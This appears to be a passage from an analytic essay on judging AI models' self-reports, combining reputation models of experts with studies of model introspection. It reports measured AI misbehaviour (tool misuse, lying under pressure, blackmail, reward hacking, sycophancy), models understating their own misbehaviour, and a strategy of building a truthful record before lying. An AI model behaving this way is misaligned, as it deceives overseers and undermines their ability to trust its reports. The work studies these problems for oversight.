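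Suppose that half of all experts are good, that the literature answers 30% of questions, and that the chemical is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Then 15% of experts know the answer. The regulator does best if the other 85% say that they don't know. If they all guess instead, she can't tell them from the experts who know, and the advice loses 85% of its value. (Value here means how much the advice reduces her average squared error.)

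If the receiver never checks anything, no expert will admit ignorance. Of all experts, 85% have no answer, including the 35% who are good but face an unanswerable question. An honest admission would therefore lower the chance that an expert is good from 50% to 41% (35/85), while a claim to know would raise it.

Checking the answer later doesn't help get experts to admit that they don't know. Suppose experts have been honest so far, and one without an answer considers guessing. He will be right half the time, and the regulator will then be certain that he is good. If he is wrong, she learns that he didn't know, but good experts don't know either when the question is unanswerable, so she puts the chance that he is good at 41%, the same as if he had admitted his ignorance. He therefore guesses, because guessing gives him an expected reputation of 71% rather than 41%.

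The claim that checking answers never works depends on the assumption that good and bad experts behave alike when they face the same incentives, so a wrong guess cannot count as proof that an expert is bad. Economists often allow the receiver to draw harsher conclusions from behaviour that she did not expect. If the regulator took every wrong guesser for a bad expert, guessing would still give an expert who does not know the answer 50% in this example, more than the 41% for an admission. But if 80% of experts were good, an admission would give him 74%, and checking answers could keep experts honest.

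Now suppose the regulator instead finds out whether the question had an answer, perhaps by asking other scientists to review the evidence. A good expert who found no answer knows that there is none. If he guesses, she will discover that he claimed to know something unknowable and conclude that he is a bad expert. He therefore admits his ignorance, which keeps his reputation at 50%.

A bad expert doesn't know whether there is an answer. If he says "I don't know", there is a 70% chance that the question proves unanswerable and his reputation stays at 50%. Otherwise the admission exposes him, since a good expert would have known. His expected reputation is therefore 35%. A guess makes him look good if the question has an answer, which happens 30% of the time, and otherwise exposes him. He does better to admit his ignorance too. If $p_g$ is the share of good experts and $p_e$ the share of answerable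 questions, all experts are honest when

$$(1-p_e)\,p_g \ge p_e \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_e \le \frac{p_g}{1+p_g}$$

The experts must also care at least slightly about the decision. Otherwise those who know the answer would have no reason to report the right one, because the regulator checks only whether an answer exists.

When half of all experts are good, they can all be fully honest only if at most a third of questions have an answer. The table shows what happens above and below this limit.

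| Questions with an answer | Good experts who say "I don't know" | Bad experts who say "I don't know" | Chance that an expert who says it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 100% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

When most questions have an answer, bad experts always guess, so saying "I don't know" proves that an expert is competent. Easier questions can also make the advice worse. As the share of questions that have an answer rises from a third to a half, more experts know the answer, but so many bad experts start guessing that the advice loses a quarter of its value.

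### Experts who don't know how competent they are

Checking whether a question has an answer gets experts to admit ignorance because good experts know that they are good. An expert who doesn't know his own competence can't tell, when he finds no answer, whether there was none or he missed it. If he guesses and the question proves unanswerable, the regulator learns only that he had no answer, which was true of every expert, so his reputation stays at 50%, the same as after an admission. If the question proves answerable, an admission exposes him as a bad expert, while a guess may pass for knowledge. He therefore loses nothing by guessing, and the check no longer produces any admissions.

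The regulator could still penalise every claim to know something unknowable, whatever the claim suggests about the expert's competence. But concern for his reputation would no longer be enough to keep the expert honest.

Davies studies experts who don't know their own competence but can avoid being tested. An expert advising a patient can recommend a treatment unconditionally or only if certain symptoms appear. Unconditional advice is right half the time, while conditional advice is right 90% of the time if the expert is competent and 50% if he isn't. If half of all experts are competent, conditional advice from an expert who doesn't know his own competence is right 70% of the time.

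The patient learns nothing about the expert's competence from simple advice. If conditional advice proves right, the chance that the expert is competent rises from 50% to 64%, and if it proves wrong, the chance falls to 17%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 50%, so the expert avoids conditional advice only if he has more to lose than to gain from a change in his reputation. For example, suppose he keeps his job only if the chance that he is competent is at least 50%, and that correct advice is worth 1 to him and the job $w$. Compared with simple advice, conditional advice gains him 0.2 from greater accuracy but adds a 30% risk of losing his job, so he gives it only if $w$ is at most 0.67.

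If experts knew whether they were competent, they would be much more willing to take this risk. A competent expert would gain 0.4 in accuracy and face only a 10% risk of losing his job, so he would give conditional advice as long as $w$ was at most 4. Incompetent experts would have to copy him, since simple advice would reveal their incompetence. The patient would learn only from whether the advice proved right, not from its type. Davies also points out that the patient can remove the risk by keeping the expert whatever happens, or by making clear that she will consult him only once.

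Lack of self-knowledge thus leads to bluffing in one model and evasion in the other, because an uninformative answer affects the sender's reputation differently in each. The receiver should be more suspicious of claims to know when an uninformative answer makes the sender look incompetent, and more suspicious of vagueness and "I don't know" when it does the sender's reputation no harm.

### Checking what a sender can know about itself

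A sender can answer a question about herself only if she has the means to know the answer. An applicant can know her exam results, but probably not how she would cope with a kind of pressure she has never experienced. An employer who can't test her under that pressure can still ask which of her claims about herself she could know to be true. If she is equally sure of all of them, he should give less weight to those he can't check.

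Checking whether a sender is informed also makes it harder to hide bad news. If the employer could find out who had taken the aptitude test, tested applicants could no longer pass as untested, and all but the very worst would gain by showing their scores. Applicants might respond by avoiding the test, so the check works best on facts that the sender cannot avoid learning.

Some of an AI model's claims about itself are easy to check in this way. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) uses invented dialogues about dangerous situations to study models that claim protective abilities they don't have. A developer can compare such a claim with the tools the model has. To check claims about dispositions, a developer can take behaviours already measured in the model and test whether it predicts its own rates better than it could from general knowledge of AI models. Blandfort and Pawar found that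 models mostly can't, so a model that claims special knowledge of its own behaviour is probably claiming too much.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of whether models know what they can know, and it concerns their ability to answer questions. The study gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions, some of which had no definite answer. A model could answer, say that the question was unclear or incomplete, or say that the answer was beyond its own abilities. The last two replies are close to Backus and Little's distinction between a question that nobody can answer and one that a particular expert can't. The table shows how well five of the models used these two replies. Scores are out of 100, and a high score means that a model usually gave the reply when it was correct and rarely confused one reason with the other.

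| Model | Factual questions: no definite answer | Factual questions: beyond its abilities | Reasoning questions: no definite answer | Reasoning questions: beyond its abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 67 | 83 | 87 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70 | 49 | 60 | 90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 | 29 | 58 | 71 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 73 | 53 | 70 | 85 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 68 | 41 | 68 | 0 |

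On factual questions, all five models were better at recognising a flawed question than their own limits. On reasoning questions, most were better at recognising their limits, but the thinking version of Qwen3-235B never correctly recognised its own, although it solved slightly more problems than the standard version. Ren and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning may lead a model to treat every problem as solvable, and so to call the question flawed when it can't find a solution. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also found that reasoning models are worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Newer models have replaced those in the table, so the scores may be out of date, but they show that a model can give better answers without being better at recognising its limits.

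Ren and colleagues trained two small Qwen models, rewarding them for giving the right reason when they could not answer. The training used only rewritten maths problems, but the models also improved on factual questions, without becoming less accurate.

A model may also fail to admit ignorance that it can detect, in which case better self-knowledge would not be enough to make it say "I don't know". *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but often don't say so. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated their chances of success before each task. These ratings helped predict which tasks they would get right, but some models did not use this information when deciding whether to answer. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2026), in which models'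 stated confidence did not guide their decisions to abstain, even when penalties for errors made abstaining the best choice.

Two other new tests distinguish the model's limits from those of the question. *AwarenessBench* (2026) has a model answer 453 expert-level questions, then asks it in a separate conversation whether it can answer each one correctly. This keeps its first answer from influencing its judgement. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses questions the model has no way to answer, such as those about events after its training or a figure missing from a document.

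None of these tests covers dispositions, and success on them may not carry over. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a model seemed to use one mechanism to judge whether it knew about a subject and another to recall the facts. It could therefore recognise a gap in its knowledge without examining its own internal states. A test for dispositions could ask a model which of its own behaviour rates it can predict, then compare its predictions with the measured rates. The test should include behaviours on which AI models differ widely, because a model could predict the others from general knowledge.

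## Measuring how well AI models know their own dispositions

A model could predict much of its own behaviour from general knowledge of AI models. A test of self-knowledge therefore needs to measure how often the model behaves in certain ways across many conditions, then compare the accuracy of the model's predictions with that of predictions from a source with no access to the model. The model's predictions are evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that they are more accurate than the other source's.

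Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies of whether models do what they say lacked such rivals. Their own study has several.

### Nine tests and twelve model settings

Besides misuse of a forbidden tool, the tests cover demographic bias in yes-or-no decisions, accuracy on exam questions, and lying under pressure. The sycophancy test measures whether the model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it. In the reward-hacking test, a wrong answer earns more points than the right one. Two tests make the model an airline's service agent and record how often it breaks the airline's rules and how often it hands a customer over to a human. The last test stages situations in which a model might use blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die. Six of the twelve model settings use small or mid-size models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and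 without reasoning.

Each test has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, these are exam subjects, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. A prediction method gives a rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, which scores zero because the prediction is constant. When it saw the exact questions, its predictions scored +0.20. Using the average of the other models' measured rates to predict Llama's, with no predictions from Llama itself, scored +0.37.

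This way of scoring gives no credit for a correct denial. Blandfort and Pawar left out 15 of the 108 combinations of model and test, six because the measurements were too noisy and nine because the model never showed the behaviour. In those nine cases there was no variation to predict, but a model that answered "never" would have been right. The correlations therefore measure whether a model knows where it is more likely to misbehave, not whether a safe model knows that it is safe.

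The tests also differ in how much of the variation in behaviour is specific to one model. Let $r_{\text{pool}}$ be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the others, and let $c$ be the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. The share of the variation that is specific to the model is then about

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

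If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, the share is 56%. It is about 4% for exam accuracy and 97% for breaking the airline's rules. A model may fail to beat its rivals at predicting its exam results because nothing about those results is specific to it, but that can't explain the same failure on the airline test.

### What the answers predict

The table shows average correlations with measured behaviour, on conditions that Blandfort and Pawar had set aside while they chose their wordings.

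| Information available | Model's answer about itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's own rates in other conditions | +0.19 | – | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record) |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |
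| Other models' measured rates | – | – | +0.53 (their average) |

More information helped the models predict themselves, but the rivals did at least as well with the same information. With the exact items, models scored 0.03 lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general (95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher). So any benefit from asking a model about itself is small.

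The models also predicted no more accurately from their own records than from other models' records. Blandfort and Pawar gave six models their own records and one another's, and had them predict the remaining rates of the model each record came from. The predictions scored +0.24 from a model's own record and +0.25 from another model's. The researchers also compared each model's answers about itself with the behaviour of every model. With the exact items, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of the others.

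Some apparent self-knowledge disappeared on the reserved conditions. In the data used for choosing wordings, models' answers fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by 0.21 on tool misuse and 0.17 on exam accuracy. On the reserved data, these advantages were −0.11 and +0.03. A study without reserved data might well have reported both advantages as findings.

Models differ most on the airline-rules test, so it is the best place to look for self-knowledge. When models were shown the opening of each episode, their predictions about themselves scored +0.11, while their answers about AI agents in general and the average behaviour of other models both scored −0.09. Self-knowledge would produce this order, but each model's score rests on only seven conditions. Other models' answers about themselves also scored higher, at +0.24, which self-knowledge cannot explain.

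Another hint of private information is that item-informed answers still correlated with the model's own behaviour (+0.12) after allowing for other models' average behaviour. This correlation appeared mostly in the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy. In a side experiment, models predicted how another, named model would do on exam items, and their predictions matched their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading an item seems to trigger the same processing the model would use to answer it, which affects the prediction whichever model the question is about. A receiver could use that information, but it doesn't come from a model knowing its own tendencies.

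Frontier models described themselves about as well as smaller ones on the four tests that allowed a comparison. The difference was +0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with scale remains possible.

### The flattering shift

Asking about the model itself changes the answer, mainly by lowering the stated rate of bad behaviour. The table shows how many percentage points the average answer was from the measured rate when models had only a description of the situation.

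| Test | Answer about itself | Answer about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 | −17 |
| Breaking airline rules | −12 | −5 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |

On average, answers about the model itself were 15 points lower than answers about AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate looks good, answers about the model itself were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it describes their data and doesn't confirm a prediction.

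Adding 15 points to every self-report would be a mistake, because on reward hacking the models' answers about themselves were already nearly right on average, while their answers to the general question were far off. Asking the general question removes most of the bias but does not make the individual figures more accurate. Over all nine tests, the typical error was 27 points for the general question and 25 points for the question about the model itself.

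Part of the shift may come from how models interpret the question. In an experiment that varied the wording, 72% of individual answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI agents in general. On the items where answers changed most, Blandfort and Pawar found that "would you" tended to produce a statement of policy ("I would not"), whereas the general question produced an estimate of frequency. A model that states its policy when the receiver wants a frequency may be neither ignorant nor dishonest.

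### Looking for withheld knowledge

The models gave stable answers but might still have been concealing something. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this with the list experiment, a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects. A model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would show. The difference between its counts with and without the sensitive behaviour on the list gives the rate at which it reports that behaviour, without any single answer revealing it. Across six models and four tests, these rates had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour (interval −0.09 to +0.10).

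Other methods each worked on only one model. Asking a question in slang and remarking that models do this all the time raised Llama 4 Maverick's correlation on tool misuse from zero to about +0.47, but did not help with the other models. A method that uses chance to give respondents deniability reached a correlation of +0.47 on sycophancy for a single model. Even there, the information came from how often the model chose the evasive option, not from graded admissions.

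Explaining how a test worked often made models' predictions of their own behaviour less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average estimate of its own reward-hacking rate was initially 75%, but it fell to zero when the description made clear that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points.

Ignorance alone would not produce that drop, so something does suppress the answers, but the suppressed knowledge seems to be about AI agents in general. On tool misuse, the models denied that they or any other named model would use the forbidden tool, while their answers about AI agents in general varied between conditions and had a correlation of +0.26 with behaviour. A receiver who got past the denial would probably learn what the model expects of AI agents. These tests can't rule out that a model consistently conceals private knowledge, whatever it is asked.

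Blandfort and Pawar list further limits. They used public tests, which models may have seen in training. That should make prediction easier, so it strengthens the negative result. But models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better than usual, which would make the measured rates wrong. In the tests with long interactions, even a model given the exact items saw only the opening and had to predict the rest. Reasoning models ran at low effort. How much of a model's behaviour counts as specific to it also depends on which other models it is compared with.

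### Teaching a model about itself

If nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies, special training might help. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour on a separate set of questions. The behaviour was how much a model's agreement with a statement depends on whether agreeing means answering "yes" or "no". On categories of question left out of the training, the correlation between Llama's predictions and its actual behaviour rose from +0.46 to +0.93.

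The training also changed the models' behaviour, moving Llama's measured tendency by 0.27 on average and Gemma 4 31B's by 0.05. A model that has learned its earlier record perfectly may therefore describe its old behaviour, so it has to be measured again after training. The improvement also did not spread consistently to the nine original tests.

A different kind of training led to an even narrower improvement. Blandfort and Pawar used 30,000 examples to train Llama to predict features of its own next response, such as the second word. Its accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation for its self-reports about rates of behaviour barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

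This second method comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), which was early evidence that models have some private access to themselves. They trained each model to answer questions about how it would respond to a given prompt, such as whether its answer would be an even number. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. After training, Llama 70B predicted its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the advantage can't be explained just by one model being more capable. Training on more examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

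In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further fine-tuning that included no new questions about itself. The model's predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests the model was working out its response afresh, not repeating a memorised description.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) object to the comparison between two models because models with different training data or built-in tendencies may differ in how well they predict a given target, even if neither introspects. The result with changed behaviour is harder to explain this way.

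The advantage was also missing for the behaviours a receiver would most want to know about. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change an answer under questioning, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. No model predicted the sentiment of its film reviews or the length of its responses better than it would have by always guessing the most common outcome. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by internally simulating the start of its response, which would not work for long responses.

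### Noticing a momentary internal state

Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested self-access more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by planting a known state in a model. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that a word such as "dust" produces and subtracted the average pattern for other words. He then added the result to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes and identified the concept before it had otherwise mentioned the word.

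Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength of injection. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. The injection didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement doesn't explain the result.

These rates depend heavily on the training and the question. Versions of the models with less training in harmlessness and honesty sometimes reported injections that had not happened. Models without any training as assistants often did so, and none of them detected real injections more often than it raised false alarms. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar question and tells the model that injections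 occur in half of the trials.

A successful answer may still include made-up details. For example, Opus 4.1 described injected thoughts as overly intense or as coming from outside, and nothing in the experiment confirms those descriptions.

Rating a state on a scale is harder to do reliably. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tracked four states, such as how happy or focused a model was, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, over 100 conversations per model. They estimated each state from the model's internal activity with a probe, a direction in that activity that separates, say, happy from sad responses. At each turn they also asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9.

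The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Even among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive link, the probe explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings when applied before the question, compared with 13.6% at the start of the answer. The question had shifted the probed state by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response shifted it just as much.

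The ratings were also unspecific. A rating tracked the probe for its own state more closely than the probes for the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations. Yet when Martorell and Bianchi artificially strengthened or weakened a state, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32. So the models use some internal information to produce a rating, but the receiver can't read the rating as a measurement of the state he asked about. Probes are imperfect too, and may capture the emotion a text expresses. The probe reading at the start of the answer may also partly reflect the number the model is about to give.

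### Describing a trait learned in training

Models can sometimes describe a habit that fine-tuning has given them. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on behaviours such as writing insecure code. As Song and colleagues describe it, the models could then describe the behaviour themselves, for example "The code I write is insecure." The emergently misaligned models discussed earlier are another example, but some of them always chose the description of an aligned system, so a model with such a trait won't necessarily report it.

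Reports of this kind may reflect common sense about which traits go together. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ruled this out by inventing 100 characters with random preferences over five features of a product, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. They trained a model to choose on behalf of each character, using examples that showed the character's choices but never stated the preferences. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature.

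The study followed Qwen3-32B through its training. After 1,000 steps, the preferences revealed by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its descriptions of those preferences correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The descriptions had become accurate even though the training never rewarded them. A receiver who compared only the choices of the two versions would see little difference between them, and would badly misjudge how far to trust one version's descriptions.

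Smaller models learned to choose nearly as well but did not learn to describe their choices. Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters even ended up with descriptions that tended to be the opposite of the truth, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accurate descriptions coincided with a shift of the learned preferences to earlier layers. The researchers think the preferences have to be in place before the layers that put them into words. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model described itself much better when they trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers.

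They also looked for a way to identify accurate reports without reading them. In 32 pairs of models, they measured the similarity between the parts used for choosing and the parts used for describing. The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate descriptions and 0.08 for the others. The two groups overlapped, so the measure can't yet be used to tell whether a particular model's report is accurate. The experiment also concerns simple preferences of invented characters, and we don't yet know whether a model could describe its own more complicated dispositions in the same way.

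### Stated preferences and actual choices

Another way to learn about a model's disposition is to ask it repeatedly which of two outcomes it prefers, then use the answers to predict its behaviour. These answers can be very consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes for each of seven models predicted 94.4% of their remaining stated choices. But a ranking that predicts stated choices may not predict behaviour, and the study's subtitle refers to a gap between the two.

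*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences from such questions to predict choices in the last round of economic games, when a player no longer has to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

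How well a model's stated preferences match its choices also depends on which answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models. When the models could give a neutral answer or abstain while stating their preferences, weak preferences dropped out of the data, and the remaining preferences matched the models' forced choices much better. When the models could also abstain from the choices, they often did, and the correlation fell to about zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues therefore argue for methods that allow for a model having no definite preference. If a model has none, a false prediction about its choices isn't a sign of ignorance or dishonesty.

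### Why the results are compatible

Lindsey asked about a state that existed inside the model at the moment of the question. Binder and colleagues asked about features of a response that the model could largely work out on the spot. In both cases, the information can be present while the model is answering, and the model only has to report it. By contrast, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate of misbehaviour across many situations isn't represented anywhere while the model answers a question, because it results from how the model would respond in each situation. If so, training can teach the model a fact about one family of situations, but can't give it a general way to look up such rates.

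Their own experiment with Llama supports this, because training on single responses improved only the prediction of single responses. They present the explanation as a hypothesis and propose searching a model's internal activity for its own rates. If the rates were there, the problem would be in reporting them.

A trait from fine-tuning lies in between. In the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, every choice for a character uses the same five weights, so they can be stored in one place and used for both choosing and describing. A model that writes insecure code in nearly every answer may similarly have one strong tendency that it can name. But a tendency to misuse a tool after the fourth message about a deadline probably has many causes that are not stored together. If so, self-reports should be most useful for simple traits that show in almost everything a model does, though these are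 also the traits a developer can most easily observe without asking.

### From these measurements to hit rates and false-alarm rates

To weigh an admission or a denial, a receiver needs the hit rate $q$ and the false-alarm rate $f$, and a correlation doesn't determine them. Suppose that a share $p$ of models has a disposition and that all models answer honestly, so that a share $r = pq + (1-p)f$ admits to it. The correlation between the answers and the truth is

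$$(q-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r(1-r)}}$$

Very different values of $q$ and $f$ can give the same correlation, as the two cases in the table do when $p$ is 10%.

| $q$ | $f$ | Correlation | Ratio of a denial | Ratio of an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A denial lowers the chance of harm from 10% to 7.6% in the upper case and to 1.9% in the lower one.

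The correlations that Blandfort and Pawar report are even further from measuring $q$ and $f$, because they compare situations within one model and don't depend on whether its predictions are too high or too low overall. If a model misuses a tool in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of cases in four situations and predicts 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, the correlation is perfect. But if the receiver counts any actual rate above 10% as harmful and any predicted rate above 10% as an admission, the model's hit rate is zero.

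Accuracy also does not determine $q$ and $f$ separately. Llama predicted its own sycophancy with 74.5% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 50% of the time, so both outcomes were about equally frequent and $q - f$ was about 0.49. This fits a model that predicts half of its sycophantic responses and hardly ever raises a false alarm, but it also fits one that predicts nearly all of them and raises a false alarm in half of the cases where it is not sycophantic.

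Lindsey's experiment gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for detecting injected thoughts. The hit rate is about 0.2, and with no false alarms in 100 trials, the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.03. If so, the model is at least about 7 times as likely to report an injected thought when there is one as when there isn't, but only about 1.2 times as likely to deny one when there isn't as when there is. A receiver can't apply these figures to dispositions, since the model may detect dispositions and injected thoughts in entirely different ways.

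Tests on models with deliberately trained traits come closer to measuring what the receiver needs. The researcher knows which versions have the trait, asks them all the same question, and counts the admissions in each group. Results on emergent misalignment already include such counts, and false confessions by models not trained to have the trait give estimates of $f$. These figures may overstate how well models know dispositions that nobody trained deliberately, if those dispositions are less uniform and harder for a model to describe.

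Blandfort and Pawar have published their measured rates and the models' answers, so anyone could choose a threshold for harmful behaviour and count admissions above and below it. The count would give estimates of $hq$ and $hf$ rather than $q$ and $f$, where $h$ is the honest share. These estimates would be rough, because only nine model settings used the forbidden tool. Even if all nine had denied using it, the true rate of admission among such models could still be as high as 28%.

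## Telling an honest mistake from a deliberate false report

When a self-report turns out to be false, the sender may have been mistaken or may have lied. One false report rarely shows which, because an honest sender with poor evidence about itself will also make false reports. The receiver can learn more by checking the sender's earlier reports or by asking again under different conditions.

### What a track record can show

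Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. A sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, but a dishonest sender can do this too and exploit its reputation later. Suppose a dishonest sender will make ten reports, and the receiver stops listening after any false one. A successful lie is worth 1 to the sender in each of the first nine reports and 20 in the last. The sender does best to tell the truth nine times and then lie, since an early lie would gain it 1 but lose it the chance of 20. The nine correct reports are no evidence of honesty, because both kinds of sender make them.

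In that example, the sender knows the truth exactly, so the first lie exposes it. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders with noisy private information, such as company insiders whose announcements move share prices. Because a false announcement may be an honest mistake, opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

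How long it takes to find a liar depends on how good the sender's evidence is. Suppose an honest sender's reports are right with probability $p$. A liar has equally good evidence but always reports the opposite, so it is right with probability $1-p$. Each correct report multiplies the odds that the sender is honest by $p/(1-p)$, and each wrong one divides them by the same amount. A receiver who starts with even odds and wants to reach 20 to 1, one way or the other, needs on average about

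$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{(2p-1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

checked reports. This is about nine when $p$ is 0.7 and about one when $p$ is 0.95, where a single correct report already takes the odds to 19 to 1. When $p$ is 0.5, no number is enough, because an honest sender and a liar are both right half of the time.

A liar who chooses when to lie takes much longer to detect. If it lies in a random one in five of its reports, each report is correct with probability $p - 0.2(2p-1)$, which is 0.62 when $p$ is 0.7. The table shows roughly how many checked reports the receiver needs to reach odds of 20 to 1 against each kind of liar.

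| How often the evidence is right | Liar who always inverts it | Liar who inverts it one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37 | 900 |
| 70% | 9 | 205 |
| 80% | 4 | 75 |
| 95% | 1 | 16 |

An occasional liar with poor evidence also regains the receiver's trust quickly after a false report. Suppose the receiver thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that a sender is honest, and $p$ is 0.7. A false report lowers the odds to about 7 to 1, and two correct reports bring them back to 9 to 1. If $p$ is 0.95, a false report lowers the odds to about 2 to 1, and the sender needs eight correct reports to recover.

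All these figures assume that the receiver knows $p$. If he doesn't, then however many reports he checks, he cannot tell an honest sender whose evidence is right 62% of the time from one whose evidence is right 70% of the time but who lies in one report out of five, because both send correct reports 62% of the time. The same problem arose earlier with a single denial, whose weight depends mainly on the product of honesty and self-knowledge. To tell the two senders apart, the receiver has to look at which reports are false and under what conditions.

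A sender's track record leaves out false reports that nobody can check. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for claims about which situations a model can tell apart. If the model claims to distinguish two situations that look the same to it, a test can prove it wrong. But if it can distinguish them and claims that it can't, it can act as if the claim were true in every test, so no test will refute it. A track record is therefore better at catching senders who exaggerate their abilities than senders who hide them.

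### Why an honest sender may shade its reports

Keeping a record can make honest senders less truthful. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who either shares the receiver's interests or is biased towards one action. One of his examples is an investor's financial adviser, who may be trying to get rid of surplus stock.

Suppose half of all advisers are honest, every adviser's evidence is right 75% of the time, and biased advisers always say "buy". If an adviser says "buy" and the asset does well, the chance she is honest falls from 50% to 43%. If the asset does badly, the chance falls to 20%. If she says "don't buy", the chance rises to 100% however the asset performs. An honest adviser whose evidence favours buying therefore damages her reputation by saying so, even when she is right.

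In Morris's model, the honest adviser wants a good reputation only so that the investor will follow her advice next time. In the example, she tells the truth as long as the next decision is less than about 12 times as important as the present one. Beyond that, the investor can no longer rely on her to say "buy" when she should. If the next decision is important enough, honest and biased advisers say the same things, so their advice on the present one is worthless.

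This result depends on advisers having imperfect knowledge. If they knew the truth exactly, the investor could treat any false report as proof of bias, and advisers who cared enough about the next decision would tell the truth. The result also depends on how liars lie. A liar who inverts its evidence, as in Sobel's model and in the table, gives honest senders no reason to distort their reports, since no particular statement is typical of liars. But if some senders always deny being harmful, denials become suspect. A safe AI model might then strategically admit to a fault it doesn't think it has, so that the receiver will believe its later reports, even though it shares the receiver's goals.

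The direction of the distortion depends on how the sender fears being seen. Morris (1997), an earlier version of the paper, also considers advisers who don't want to seem badly informed. Like the experts who wanted to look competent, they have a reason to lie only when their evidence is very surprising. In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) find circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the suspect position to improve their reputation.

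Keeping records also has benefits in Morris's model. A biased adviser may lie less to protect her reputation, and the investor gradually learns whom to trust. These benefits may be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on how important each of the two decisions is.

### Do the errors favour the sender?

An honest sender with noisy but unbiased evidence should err in its own favour about as often as against it. The chance that ten of its errors would all be in its favour is then about one in a thousand, whereas a liar's errors should nearly all serve its interests.

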